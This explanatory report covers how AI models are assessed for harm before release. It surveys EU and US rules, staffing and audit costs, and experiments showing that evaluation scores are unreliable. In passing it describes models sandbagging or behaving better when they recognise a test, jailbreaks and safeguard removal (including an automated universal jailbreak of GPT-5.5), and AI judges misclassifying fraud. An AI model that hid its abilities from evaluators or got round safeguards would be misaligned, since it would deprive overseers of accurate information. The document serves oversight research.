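# Whether AI Models Can Be Reliably Assessed for Harm Before Release, Across Many Developers

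## What a pre-release harm assessment is

A pre-release harm assessment is an investigation of whether a new AI model could cause serious harm, carried out before the public can use it. The developer, meaning the organisation that trains or substantially modifies a model and makes it available, tests the model for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, checks the safeguards around it, and judges whether the remaining risk is low enough to allow release. Each test or measurement is called an evaluation. The developer usually runs most of the evaluations itself, sometimes with outside help.

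Pre-release harm assessment developed around frontier models, those at or near the highest level of capability at the time. These models are general tools, so one that can find faults in its owner's software can also find them in a hospital's. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) names four dangers that an assessment must always cover: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and manipulation of whole populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. The Code is the European Union's guide for companies that must comply with its AI law, and it gives an unusually complete description of how an assessment should run.

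### One model, from first list to release

Suppose a company has just trained a general-purpose language model called Larch. It writes good software, answers graduate-level biology questions, and can work for hours with a web browser and a command line. The company wants to sell access to it soon.

Staff begin by listing the harms Larch might plausibly cause and writing a scenario for each one that describes who does what, how the model helps, and where the plan would fail without that help. If the hard part of making a biological weapon is laboratory technique, a quiz on virology measures the wrong thing. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, similarly says reviewers should consider, for example, whether a test of pathogen knowledge measures the ability to build a weapon or only general knowledge of microbiology.

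At this stage the company also sets its thresholds, the levels of ability at which it will require stronger safeguards or hold a model back. It records them in its safety framework, a published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. Under the Code, the thresholds must be measurable, and at least one must be above anything the model has reached. The company should also set them before it sees the results, because once it knows the score, it can usually find a reason to set a threshold just above it.

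Next, testers measure what Larch can do with its safeguards off. Developers train most commercial models to refuse dangerous requests, but testers can't judge a model's abilities from its refusals. Somebody may later find a wording that gets round the refusal, or steal the model and retrain it. So testers prefer a "helpful-only" version that doesn't refuse, and they try to get the most out of it, which is known as elicitation. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the British government's AI testing body, the AI Security Institute (AISI), describes methods that include rewording prompts, adjusting the model's settings, training it further on the subject, and building a harness, which is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and the chance to retry. Weak elicitation can make a dangerous model look harmless. Testers can also overestimate a model if they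 tune the harness on the same tasks they later score, so AISI keeps practice tasks and test tasks separate.

The tests differ a good deal in cost. Automated question sets are cheap. In agent tasks the model has to do something, such as find a hidden "flag" inside a target computer system. Domain experts can spend days probing the model by hand, and in a human uplift study researchers compare people who have the model with people who have only ordinary tools such as internet search. The AI Security Institute arranges these in tiers:

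- Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report.
- If those turn up something worrying, manual elicitation and some expert probing take another one to two weeks.
- A large jump in ability calls for full expert testing, possibly with an uplift study, and that can take several weeks.

Larch could go through all of these tiers and occupy a team for more than a month. AISI called the scheme an ideal it was still working towards, and it left open how well a cheap tier predicts the result of an expensive one. This matters because if the cheap tests miss a danger, nobody starts the expensive ones.

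A model may be able to do something and never do it unasked, so the company also tests how Larch tends to behave, including whether it deceives its users, exceeds its permissions, resists correction or interferes with monitoring. Testers typically stage a situation in which the model could misbehave and watch what it does. Larch may recognise that the situation is staged, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave better than it would in real use. It may also deliberately underperform, which is called sandbagging. Samwald and colleagues' definition of deception includes cases where a model detects that it is being evaluated and does worse than it could.

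Testers then turn the safeguards back on and try to get past them. Larch might have refusal training, filters on inputs and outputs, and access limits that reserve some functions for vetted customers. How the company plans to release the model matters as much as how well the filters score. If Larch runs only on the company's own servers, the company can tighten a filter or close an account. If Larch is an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, users can run it without the filters and train the refusals away. The same test results can therefore support releasing Larch on the company's servers and rule out releasing it as an open-weight model.

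Theft of a model has the same effect as an open release, so the assessment should cover the company's security. The Code requires the company to design its defences to withstand at least hostile insiders and an outside group of about ten experienced professionals with several months and a budget of up to €1 million.

The company then estimates the remaining risk in each scenario by judging how likely the harm is and how bad it would be, given how the safeguards actually performed. The Code allows these estimates to be in numbers or words, such as "unlikely" and "high impact". It also requires a safety margin, because Larch may improve after the tests, the testers may not have brought out its full ability, and users may defeat the safeguards.

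The company may go ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable. Otherwise it withholds Larch, restricts who can use it or strengthens the safeguards, and then repeats the listing, testing and weighing. The Code applies this rule to the company's own use of a model as well as to sales. That matters because developers often use a new model inside the company (internal deployment) before anyone outside has access to it.

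When developers release a model, they usually publish a system card, which reports the tests and safeguards. Some also publish a risk report, a written argument about how much risk their models pose and why. Companies that follow the Code must give the regulator more than they publish: a detailed justification for calling the risk acceptable, the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

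Under the Code, later events can reopen the judgement. The company may give Larch a new tool, more computing time per question or another round of training. An outsider may publish a better harness, or an accident with a similar model may expose a danger that the tests missed. If the company changes the model in a way that matters, it must finish a new assessment before releasing the changed version. It must also send the regulator a new report every six months on its most capable models, with some exceptions.

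Samwald and colleagues set lighter requirements for a model that looks no more dangerous than an earlier "safe reference model". The new model must score no higher than the reference model on lightweight benchmarks, and the company must know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk. The company can then skip the six-monthly updates and the public summary. This saves repeated work, but the reference model need not have been fully assessed. A model already on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025 can qualify as a reference model if there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

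### Measuring and deliberating

Some of these steps are measurement. Another team can check, for example, that Larch solved 12 of 40 intrusion tasks with this harness and ten attempts per task. Deciding whether that result makes an attack on a power grid noticeably more likely, and whether that is acceptable, requires deliberation rather than another test. The AI Security Institute says that evaluation results do not translate into assessments of risk at all without detailed modelling of how a capability leads to harm.

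A company can test a model well and still misjudge the results. The Frontier Model Forum lists the usual errors: treating a failure to find danger as proof that there is none, picking the favourable results and explaining away the others, and assuming that attackers will not try a simple trick. Somebody has to read the company's argument to find these errors, because running the tests again would not reveal them.

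Reviewers need time to read the argument, and a fixed launch date limits that time. If the last results arrive on a Thursday for a Monday release, there is time to polish the system card but little else. Reviewers also have to be free to object without risking their jobs, and whoever makes the decision must be able to say no, even when that would hurt the company. The reasons for the decision should be in writing so that an outside reader can find the weak inference and the company can later work out which assumption failed.

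In the arrangement the Code treats as sufficient, a board committee or independent body oversees risk, and the executive who monitors it must not also run research or product development. Staff should be able to challenge decisions, and the company must give the people responsible enough money, computing power and information. As signs of a healthy culture, Samwald and colleagues suggest anonymous surveys showing that staff are comfortable raising concerns, and no retaliation against those who report concerns to the authorities. The Code places the duty not to proceed on the company as a whole, and none of the roles it lists, including the monitoring executive's, carries a stated power to stop a release.

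### "Reliable" and "at scale"

An assessment is reliable if competent assessors would reach the same finding and if that finding predicts harm in use.

Agreement is the easier condition to check. Two teams can test Larch separately and compare results. For a single evaluation, the Code calls this reproducibility, meaning that others get consistent results from the same data, code and conditions. But two teams may agree because they share a bad test. Prediction requires what the Code calls external validity, meaning that the result is a fair proxy for how the model behaves outside the test. This is hard to establish for the gravest harms because they are rare, and because a company that adds safeguards after an alarming result may prevent the harm the result predicted. In a document written before February 2025, the AI Security Institute considered the science too young for anyone to certify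 a system as safe, and described an independent evaluation as a snapshot of abilities and weaknesses.

"At scale" means that this holds for all developers whose models could do serious harm, not only those with the most resources. When California's legislature passed its own law, it found that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future. Rules still tend to be less strict for small firms. The Code lets them put less detail in their reports and offers them help from the regulator, which is a sensible way to limit paperwork. But a company's small size doesn't make its model less dangerous, and a small company may have nobody who can run a biology uplift study.

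Three kinds of assessor evaluate models before release. The developer knows the model best and has the fullest access to it, but also gains the most from releasing it. A private outside assessor is a company or non-profit that tests the model or reviews the developer's assessment, with whatever access it can get. A government assessor, such as AISI, can use secret knowledge about weapons and attackers that no private body has.

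### What the law requires

Four sets of rules matter most in Europe and the United States, and only the EU's directly require a developer to assess its models. The other three, from California, New York and Illinois, require large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise the assessments they make under it.

According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate "systemic" (large-scale) risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. The rules apply to models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a threshold that may change, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025).

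These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the power to enforce them followed on 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, its AI Office can now demand information, obtain access to a model for evaluations, order a company to reduce a risk, impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The office prefers to start with technical talks and may use these powers if talks are not enough.

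In 2026 the EU postponed the Act's rules for "high-risk" AI systems, a separate category from general-purpose models. Those rules now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The delay does not directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* pointed out while the change was still under negotiation.

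Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary, and most of the relevant providers have signed. Signing helps a company show that it complies with the Act, but is not conclusive evidence. A signatory must complete the whole sequence described for Larch before release. The AI Office receives the report by the time the model reaches the market, or up to 15 business days later if the office accepts that the company is acting in good faith and the company sends an interim version. Europe has therefore made assessment compulsory, but developers still decide whether to release a model and don't have to wait for permission.

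The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, imposes the duty indirectly. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. Developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must describe, among other things, how they set and assess thresholds, use outside assessors, and review the results before deploying a model. They must also publish, with each new frontier model, summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

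The statute prescribes no particular test. It requires a company to run the tests its own framework promises, so a company can comply with little testing if its framework promises little. Developers at or below the revenue line only have to publish basic facts with a new model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses, and don't have to include anything about dangerous capabilities.

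New York's RAISE Act closely follows the Californian text. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, requires large developers to describe their approach "in detail". They must also file a disclosure statement with a new state office before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement covers only ownership, addresses and contacts, so it doesn't require any further assessment. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

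Illinois added an outside check, which is the first of its kind and has no equivalent in the other two states, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the annual audits start on 1 January 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The duty to have a framework also starts in 2028 in the text that the state senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The auditor and the developer may not hold a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, examines the company's internal controls and reports whether it has substantially complied. The company must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. The audit provisions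 concern the company's conduct and do not require the auditor to test a model or decide whether the developer's thresholds were sensible.

Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* interprets all three state laws as binding any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, which includes practically every major developer in the world. The laws also face federal opposition. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome" national standard. New York completed its law after that order, and Illinois passed a stricter one.

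## How much assessment work there is

The amount of work depends on how many models need an assessment and how much effort each assessment takes, and neither number is well established. There seems to be no official list of the models above the legal thresholds, so researchers estimate the totals from what developers disclose.

### Models and developers above the thresholds

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, has identified 33 publicly known models that probably took at least 10^25 operations to train, the EU threshold, and 22 more that may have. Twelve developers made the 33, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. The list stops at mid-2025, so the current total is higher. The list also relies on a lot of inference. Where a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI estimates training computation from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models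 whose training computation it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

Sources disagree about which developers have crossed California's threshold of 10^26 operations. In 2025 *SB 53 FAQs* counted two developers publicly known to have crossed it, OpenAI and xAI. Epoch AI's list puts xAI's Grok-3 above the threshold and, speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, but gives no OpenAI model a figure that high.

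Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how the totals will grow. They projected the world's supply of AI computing, assumed that 30–40% of it goes into training released models, and divided that share among large and small models in the same proportions as in 2017–2023. The table gives their median forecast, with the 90% range in brackets.

| By the end of | Models above 10^25 | Models above 10^26 |
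|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

These are running totals, which include models released years earlier. The yearly workload depends more on the increase, which is roughly 32 new models above 10^25 in 2026 and 48 in 2028. Kumar and Manning checked their method against 2020–2023, and the true counts fell inside their ranges every time. That is a fairly weak test, because they had fitted the method to data from the same years.

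Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. This is close to Kumar and Manning's figure, but both forecasts draw on the same Epoch AI database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be. The database also covers only "notable" models, such as record-setting or widely used ones, so it probably undercounts models well behind the frontier.

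The totals rise so fast because the thresholds are fixed while training runs grow. The computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a threshold set at the frontier is a tenth of the frontier level about 17 months later. California's law allows for this growth by requiring a state department to review the definitions every year and recommend changes, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

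Developers are harder to count than models, particularly those above the $500 million revenue line, because many are private companies, but two other counts can serve as rough substitutes. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists 20 companies that had promised to publish a safety framework, 12 of which had done so. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, five developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI) have agreed to let the US government's testing centre evaluate models before release.

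The EU's AI Office wrote to more than 30 companies about copyright and training data in August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the office also sent safety questions to some of the most advanced developers but did not publish how many. New York may produce the first official count of large frontier developers, because they will have to file statements with its financial regulator, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*.

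### From releases to staff

A simple formula turns these counts into work:

person-weeks per year = developers × releases per developer × harm areas × person-weeks per area

As an illustration, if 5 leading developers each release 6 models a year, and assessors spend 6 person-weeks testing each model in each of 4 harm areas, the work takes 5 × 6 × 4 × 6 = 720 person-weeks a year, or 16 full-time staff working 45 weeks each. Another 20 developers with 4 releases each would add 1,920 person-weeks, or about 43 staff, bringing the total to about 59. For comparison, 40 of the 140 staff at the EU's AI Office worked on AI safety shortly before its enforcement powers began, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

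Some of the inputs can be replaced with real figures. The assumed number of leading developers, five, matches the number with US testing agreements. If the 20 companies that promised safety frameworks are the whole field, there are 15 further developers instead of 20, and assessing them takes 32 staff instead of 43. The assumed four harm areas match the EU's Code of Practice. The state laws list three or four, while Help Net Security reports that the European Commission's own list has a fifth, threats to fundamental rights. With a fifth area, assessing the leading developers takes 20 staff instead of 16.

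The number of releases is a bigger problem. The example has 110 a year, more than three times the 32 new models above 10^25 that Kumar and Manning's medians imply for 2026. Part of the gap comes from how models are counted. Epoch AI's forecast treats DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 as one model, because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. But R1 was released separately and had new reasoning abilities, so a careful assessor would want to test it. Assessing only the 32 would take 768 person-weeks, or 17 staff, compared with 59 staff for all 110. The staff needed depends largely on how much a model has to change before it needs its own assessment.

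The figure of six person-weeks per area is the weakest input to the estimate. The AI Security Institute's testing tiers range from a few days to several weeks, but these are elapsed times and don't show how many people were involved. If a thorough biology assessment takes twelve person-weeks, the biology part of the estimate doubles.

The example also assumes that only one party does each assessment. If a developer, a private assessor and a government body each test a model independently, the total could be up to three times as large.

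### Releases don't arrive evenly

Sixteen staff would be enough for the leading developers only if the 30 releases were spread evenly through the year. In the example, one model takes 24 person-weeks to assess, so five or six people must work on it at once to finish in 30 days. Assessing three models in the same month would take about 17 people.

If the 30 releases fell at random and each assessment took 30 days, three or more assessments would be under way about 45% of the time, and four or more nearly a quarter of the time. Four assessments at once need 22 people. A team of 16 would therefore be short-handed for much of the year and underused for much of the rest.

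Real releases may cluster more than random ones, since competitors watch each other's launches. Kumar and Manning cite an Epoch AI count of six models above 10^25 FLOP released in the two months to mid-April 2025. Their forecast for the whole of 2025 implies about 22, or an average of fewer than four every two months.

Staff are not interchangeable either. A specialist in computer intrusion can't run a virology test when the virologist is busy with another company's model. If 16 people are split evenly across four areas, one absence removes a quarter of an area's staff, which matters in a busy month. An assessor can hire enough people for the busiest periods and accept idle time in between, ask developers to wait, or do less on each model. When the assessor can't delay the launch, I expect it will usually do less on each model.

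### How depth changes the cost

An assessor who spends three weeks with a model and one who spends a year inside the company can both say they assessed it. To distinguish such cases, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed four assurance levels, based on how much an outside audit verifies and how much it takes on the developer's word. The costs are the paper's loose estimates, and the last column gives the position in January 2026.

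| Level | Length | What it can detect | What it can miss | Rough cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; gaps between documents and practice; any concealment | $300,000–600,000 | Peak of present practice |
| 2, moderate | Months at least | Sloppy safety work; favourable results picked out from the rest | Problems in areas not sampled; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Expected in early to mid-2026, given investment |
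| 3, high | Several years | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year | Not yet feasible |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Not yet feasible |

At level 1 the auditor queries several versions of the model, can switch off some of the filters, and reads a limited set of internal documents. At level 2 the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests, interviews staff in several departments, and checks that the audited model is the one customers get. At level 3 the auditor can inspect every model and decision. Level 4 adds unannounced visits and checks on the computing hardware, and Brundage and colleagues compare it to verifying an arms control treaty. They recommend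 level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and want the most advanced companies to move to level 2 soon.

The depth of an audit also affects how much work must be repeated for each release. A level 1 audit covers one system, so it has to be redone every time. At higher levels, more of the effort goes into examining the company's records, staff and procedures, which stay much the same from one model to the next. For a company that releases six models a year, the reduction in repeated work would offset some of the extra work of a deeper audit.

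Level 1 audits of all 110 releases in the example would cost $33–66 million a year. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The leading companies can afford these audits, but start-ups may not be able to, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some might drop a product rather than go through even a light audit.

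Qualified people are scarcer than money. Brundage and colleagues think outside assessors could probably meet demand at the lower levels of assessment by recruiting from related professions, but not immediately if every frontier developer wanted the highest level. Automation may reduce the work per model, though they expect assessors may need to spend the savings on more computing power for tests as the stakes rise.

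### Work that a count of releases misses

Assessors also have to test the safeguards, examine the company's security, and read the argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. This work isn't divided by harm area.

Updates add to the assessment work, since developers often change a model without announcing a new one. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose checking the things that change fastest most often, with a deep review of governance once or twice a year, a fresh review after a release or serious incident, and continuous automated monitoring of the model's behaviour. This adds a fixed amount of work per developer to the formula, on top of the work per release.

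Companies also use models they haven't released. The Code of Practice covers this internal use, but the EU law behind it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market from its definition of a general-purpose model. *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (Huxiu, 2026), a legal commentary, argues that this leaves it unclear whether the law's safety duties apply to unreleased models. California requires large developers to send the state a risk assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, according to *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (National Law Review, 2026). If each of the five leading developers had two internal versions a year that needed full assessment, that would add 240 person-weeks of work, or about five staff.

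Modified open-weight models could add far more assessment work. Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, counted 3,030,698 public model repositories on Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing AI models. Most are probably harmless, and many are small or nearly identical to others. But if even one in 10,000 needed the full 24 person-weeks, the work would occupy about 160 people for a year, nearly three times as many as all 25 developers in the example would need.

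Nobody could assess every modified version before release, since anyone can modify a model and upload it the same day. A more practical approach is to assess the original model on the assumption that people will retrain it and remove its safeguards. This makes the first assessment more work, and it still can't cover every new dataset or technique that people later use.

### Assessing the riskiest models first

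Most models may not need a full assessment. Assessors could examine the most capable ones thoroughly and give the rest a quick check. If the 20 additional developers' models got one person-week per harm area instead of six, the total in the example would fall from 59 staff to about 23.

Kumar and Manning's figures support this reply. Kumar and Manning also forecast how many new models each year will come within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. Their median forecast stays at 14–16 through 2028, with a range of about 6 to 35. Assessing fifteen models at 24 person-weeks each would take only eight staff, and that number would hardly grow. Training computation is also easier to measure than danger, so it is a convenient first filter.

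A moving threshold releases models from scrutiny without making them any safer. By 2028, a model would need about 10^27 operations to be within a factor of ten of the largest. Kumar and Manning's medians imply that roughly 34 new models would exceed California's present threshold of 10^26 that year, and about 19 of those would fall below 10^27 and get only the quick check. Some of them could match the models that alarmed assessors in 2026, and might come from companies with much weaker safeguards. Kumar and Manning note that the choice between a fixed and a moving threshold depends on whether danger comes from a model's absolute scale or from its position relative to the frontier. For help with a biological weapon, absolute ability seems to matter more, although defences may improve in the meantime.

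Specialised models can fall below a computation threshold. ESM3, which designs proteins, took about 10^24 operations to train, a tenth of the EU threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the European Commission could still place it in the strictest category, because the Act allows designation based on capabilities. This power helps only if somebody has already examined a small model closely enough to warn that it may be dangerous. Brundage and colleagues suggest separate thresholds for particular dangers, which would catch some of these cases.

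Training computation is also becoming a worse guide to what general models can do. A model can perform better when given more computing time per question, so two models trained with the same amount of computation can perform quite differently in use. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that the EU threshold does not account for the computing time used to answer questions.

Sorting models by test results instead of computation avoids some of these problems, but the quick check must then be able to spot a model that needs a full one. Level 1 audits can miss abilities that only skilled elicitation brings out, and a quick check would be even shallower. Brundage and colleagues also consider letting expert regulators grant rapid exemptions, and accept that any such scheme will exempt some dangerous models and burden some harmless ones.

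Assessors could look for these mistakes by fully assessing a random sample of the lower tier. Assessing 8 of the 80 lower-tier releases in the example would take 192 person-weeks, or about four staff. This takes little staff time and is worth doing, but it would find common errors much more reliably than rare ones. If two of the 80 models were dangerous, a sample of eight would include at least one of them about 19% of the time.

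## Experiments on the reliability of tests

The staffing estimates assume that an evaluation gives a usable answer. Researchers have checked this by repeating evaluations, changing the software around the model, giving the same model to several institutes, and comparing how models behave in tests and in real use. In many of these experiments, the score changed a lot even though the model stayed the same.

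### Sampling error

A score depends partly on chance, because a test contains a limited number of tasks and another equally fair set would give a slightly different result. For a score p on n independent tasks, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). If a model solves half of 100 tasks, the margin is about ±10 percentage points. Larch, the imaginary model that solved 12 of 40 intrusion tasks, has an interval of roughly 16% to 44%. If its developer had set a threshold at 40%, this test could not show whether Larch was above or below it.

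Adding tasks to a test reduces its margin of error slowly. Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks, and measuring a 50% score to within one percentage point takes about 9,600. Few dangerous-capability tests could be that large, because experts have to write and check each task.

If a model fails once in 1,000 runs on average, the chance of seeing n runs without a failure is 0.999^n, which drops below 5% at about 3,000 runs. So a tester needs about 3,000 clean runs to rule out a 1-in-1,000 failure rate with 95% confidence. If one run fails, the tester needs about 4,700 runs in total. A model that handles a million tasks a day could pass this test and still fail hundreds of times a day. Ruling out a one-in-a-million failure rate takes about three million clean runs. The calculation holds only if the test runs resemble real use, and attackers choose inputs because they are unusual.

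Repeating the same tasks helps only up to a point. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two models that attempted each of 79 computer-security tasks ten times. One model solved 45 of the tasks on some attempts but not others, and the other model did the same on 39. With a single attempt per task, the results on about half of the test would have depended partly on luck. The uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

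The right way to count repeated attempts depends on the harm. A model that succeeds on 10% of independent attempts will succeed at least once in ten tries 65% of the time. An intruder who can see whether an attack worked can keep trying, so the 65% is more relevant for intrusion. For this reason, OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), its guidance for outside assessors, recommends considering the expected cost per success as well as the success rate. An attack that works 2% of the time at $20 an attempt costs about $1,000 per success, which many criminals could afford.

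### Harness, budget and faulty tasks

When a model works as an agent, its score also depends on the harness, the software that runs it. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing intrusion, when the harness used "compaction", a technique that keeps the relevant parts of a long run available to the model. An assessor who left out compaction would have underestimated what an attacker who used it could do with GPT-5.5.

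Test results also depend on the budget, which testers usually set in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. On one of AISI's cyber ranges, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, according to OpenAI, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. The result at 100 million tokens is therefore a lower bound on what the models could do. A finding that a model "cannot" complete an attack means only that it did not do so within the budget, and the same money tends to buy more tokens over time.

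Harnesses also change the results of safeguard tests. AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single attack pattern that got past the safeguards on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. They then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that inserted the pattern automatically and kept it in place over many turns. A tester who only typed prompts by hand would have measured how well the safeguards resist a weaker attacker.

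OpenAI recommends that assessors use the strongest harness they can build when they want to find out whether a model could do something dangerous. To compare two models, though, assessors need the same tasks, budget and scoring for both, with either a shared harness or a fixed set of harnesses chosen in advance. Otherwise the difference between the scores may come from the engineering rather than the models. Safeguard tests should match a particular attacker's resources, since an unlimited budget can make a risk look larger than it is. One test can't serve all of these purposes well, so a published score is hard to interpret unless the assessor states the test's purpose.

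Test tasks can be faulty. OpenAI lists wrong answer keys, ambiguous instructions, missing files, unreliable services and marking rules that require details the task didn't mention. These faults lower scores, but others raise them, such as a hidden file that contains the answer or a code repository whose history includes the correct fix.

A related problem is contamination, in which a model has seen the tasks during training or finds the answers online during the test. In a test of dangerous ability, this makes the model look more dangerous than it is, which is a safer mistake than underestimating the danger. In a test of behaviour, it can make the model look safer than it is, because a model that has seen the scenario may have learned the approved response. OpenAI advises assessors to use private or new tasks where possible, and to check whether a model can reproduce details of a task before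 solving it.

### Joint tests by several governments

In late 2024 an international network of government testing bodies checked whether different teams would get the same results from the same model. Teams from the United States, Britain and Singapore each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on public benchmarks. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives the results for school mathematics (GSM8K) and reading comprehension (SQuAD2.0):

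| Institute | Mathematics, % correct | Reading, F1 score | Instructions in the reading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, later corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 | Basic, with four worked examples |
| Britain | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | Basic, no examples |
| United States | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | Detailed, with step-by-step reasoning |

The F1 score combines how much of the right answer a model gives with how little it adds that is wrong.

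In mathematics, the Singaporean and American teams' scores differed by 6.5 points, although all three teams had used the same general method. The teams shared their code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to how their software extracted the final answer from the model's text, and to different limits on the length of the model's reasoning. Singapore's corrected score was almost the same as the American one.

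The gap in reading was larger, and no bug explained it. The American team had spent more time improving its instructions. Either improved or basic instructions are reasonable, depending on whether the aim is to measure how well the model can perform or how it performs in typical use. These choices moved the score by more than nine points, while the teams reported margins of error of around half a point, so anyone who saw only one institute's score would have been much too confident in it.

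These were easy tests with clear answers, and Llama 3.1 was not an agent. The network's third exercise, in 2025, covered agents and had nine participants. In the cybersecurity part, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two open models on two sets of hacking tasks. They started from a common set-up and then changed one thing at a time.

Most of the changes had little effect. Seah and colleagues found that neither rewording the instructions nor removing one of the tools made a significant difference. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no additional successes. One model ran out of tokens on about 81% of its failed attempts at the harder tasks, but it failed just as often with twice the limit. This seems to contradict AISI's result on its cyber range. The likely explanation is that only stronger models can make use of the extra tokens, so an assessor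 can't set a limit once and keep it for later models.

The teams also varied "temperature", the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Higher temperatures reduced one model's success rate and left the other's unchanged. Seah and colleagues name Model E as the one affected, but UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a shorter account of the same work, names Model F, so one of the two must be wrong.

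The teams read the transcripts and found that the models had run into faults in their virtual machines on 13–40% of the tasks they failed. UK AISI notes that these tasks were still solvable in other ways, and that more capable models probably would have solved them. Even so, the faults may have lowered the scores, and the teams would not have found them from the scores alone.

The other part of the exercise tested whether agents refuse to commit fraud or leak private information. Singapore ran two models on 156 tasks in each of nine languages, and the participants marked the results by hand. The larger model behaved safely in about 46% of cases on average and the smaller one in about 23%. These figures reflect skill as well as safety, because on some of the harmless tasks an agent also failed if it couldn't use the tools. About 30% of the harmless tasks in English ended in that kind of failure.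 Poor tool use therefore lowered an agent's safety score on some tasks, and may have made it look safe on others only because it couldn't complete a harmful action.

Two AI models also marked the same work and disagreed with the human markers on about 23% and 28% of cases. In most languages, the AI judges were more lenient. In one task, an agent had to move money from stolen accounts to a personal one. The human markers recognised this as malicious, but the AI judges classed it as harmless. With 156 tasks, the sampling margin on a 46% score is about ±8 points, so the choice of judge could matter more than the choice of tasks. Human markers also disagreed with one another, for example over whether an agent may send unredacted personal data to a doctor.

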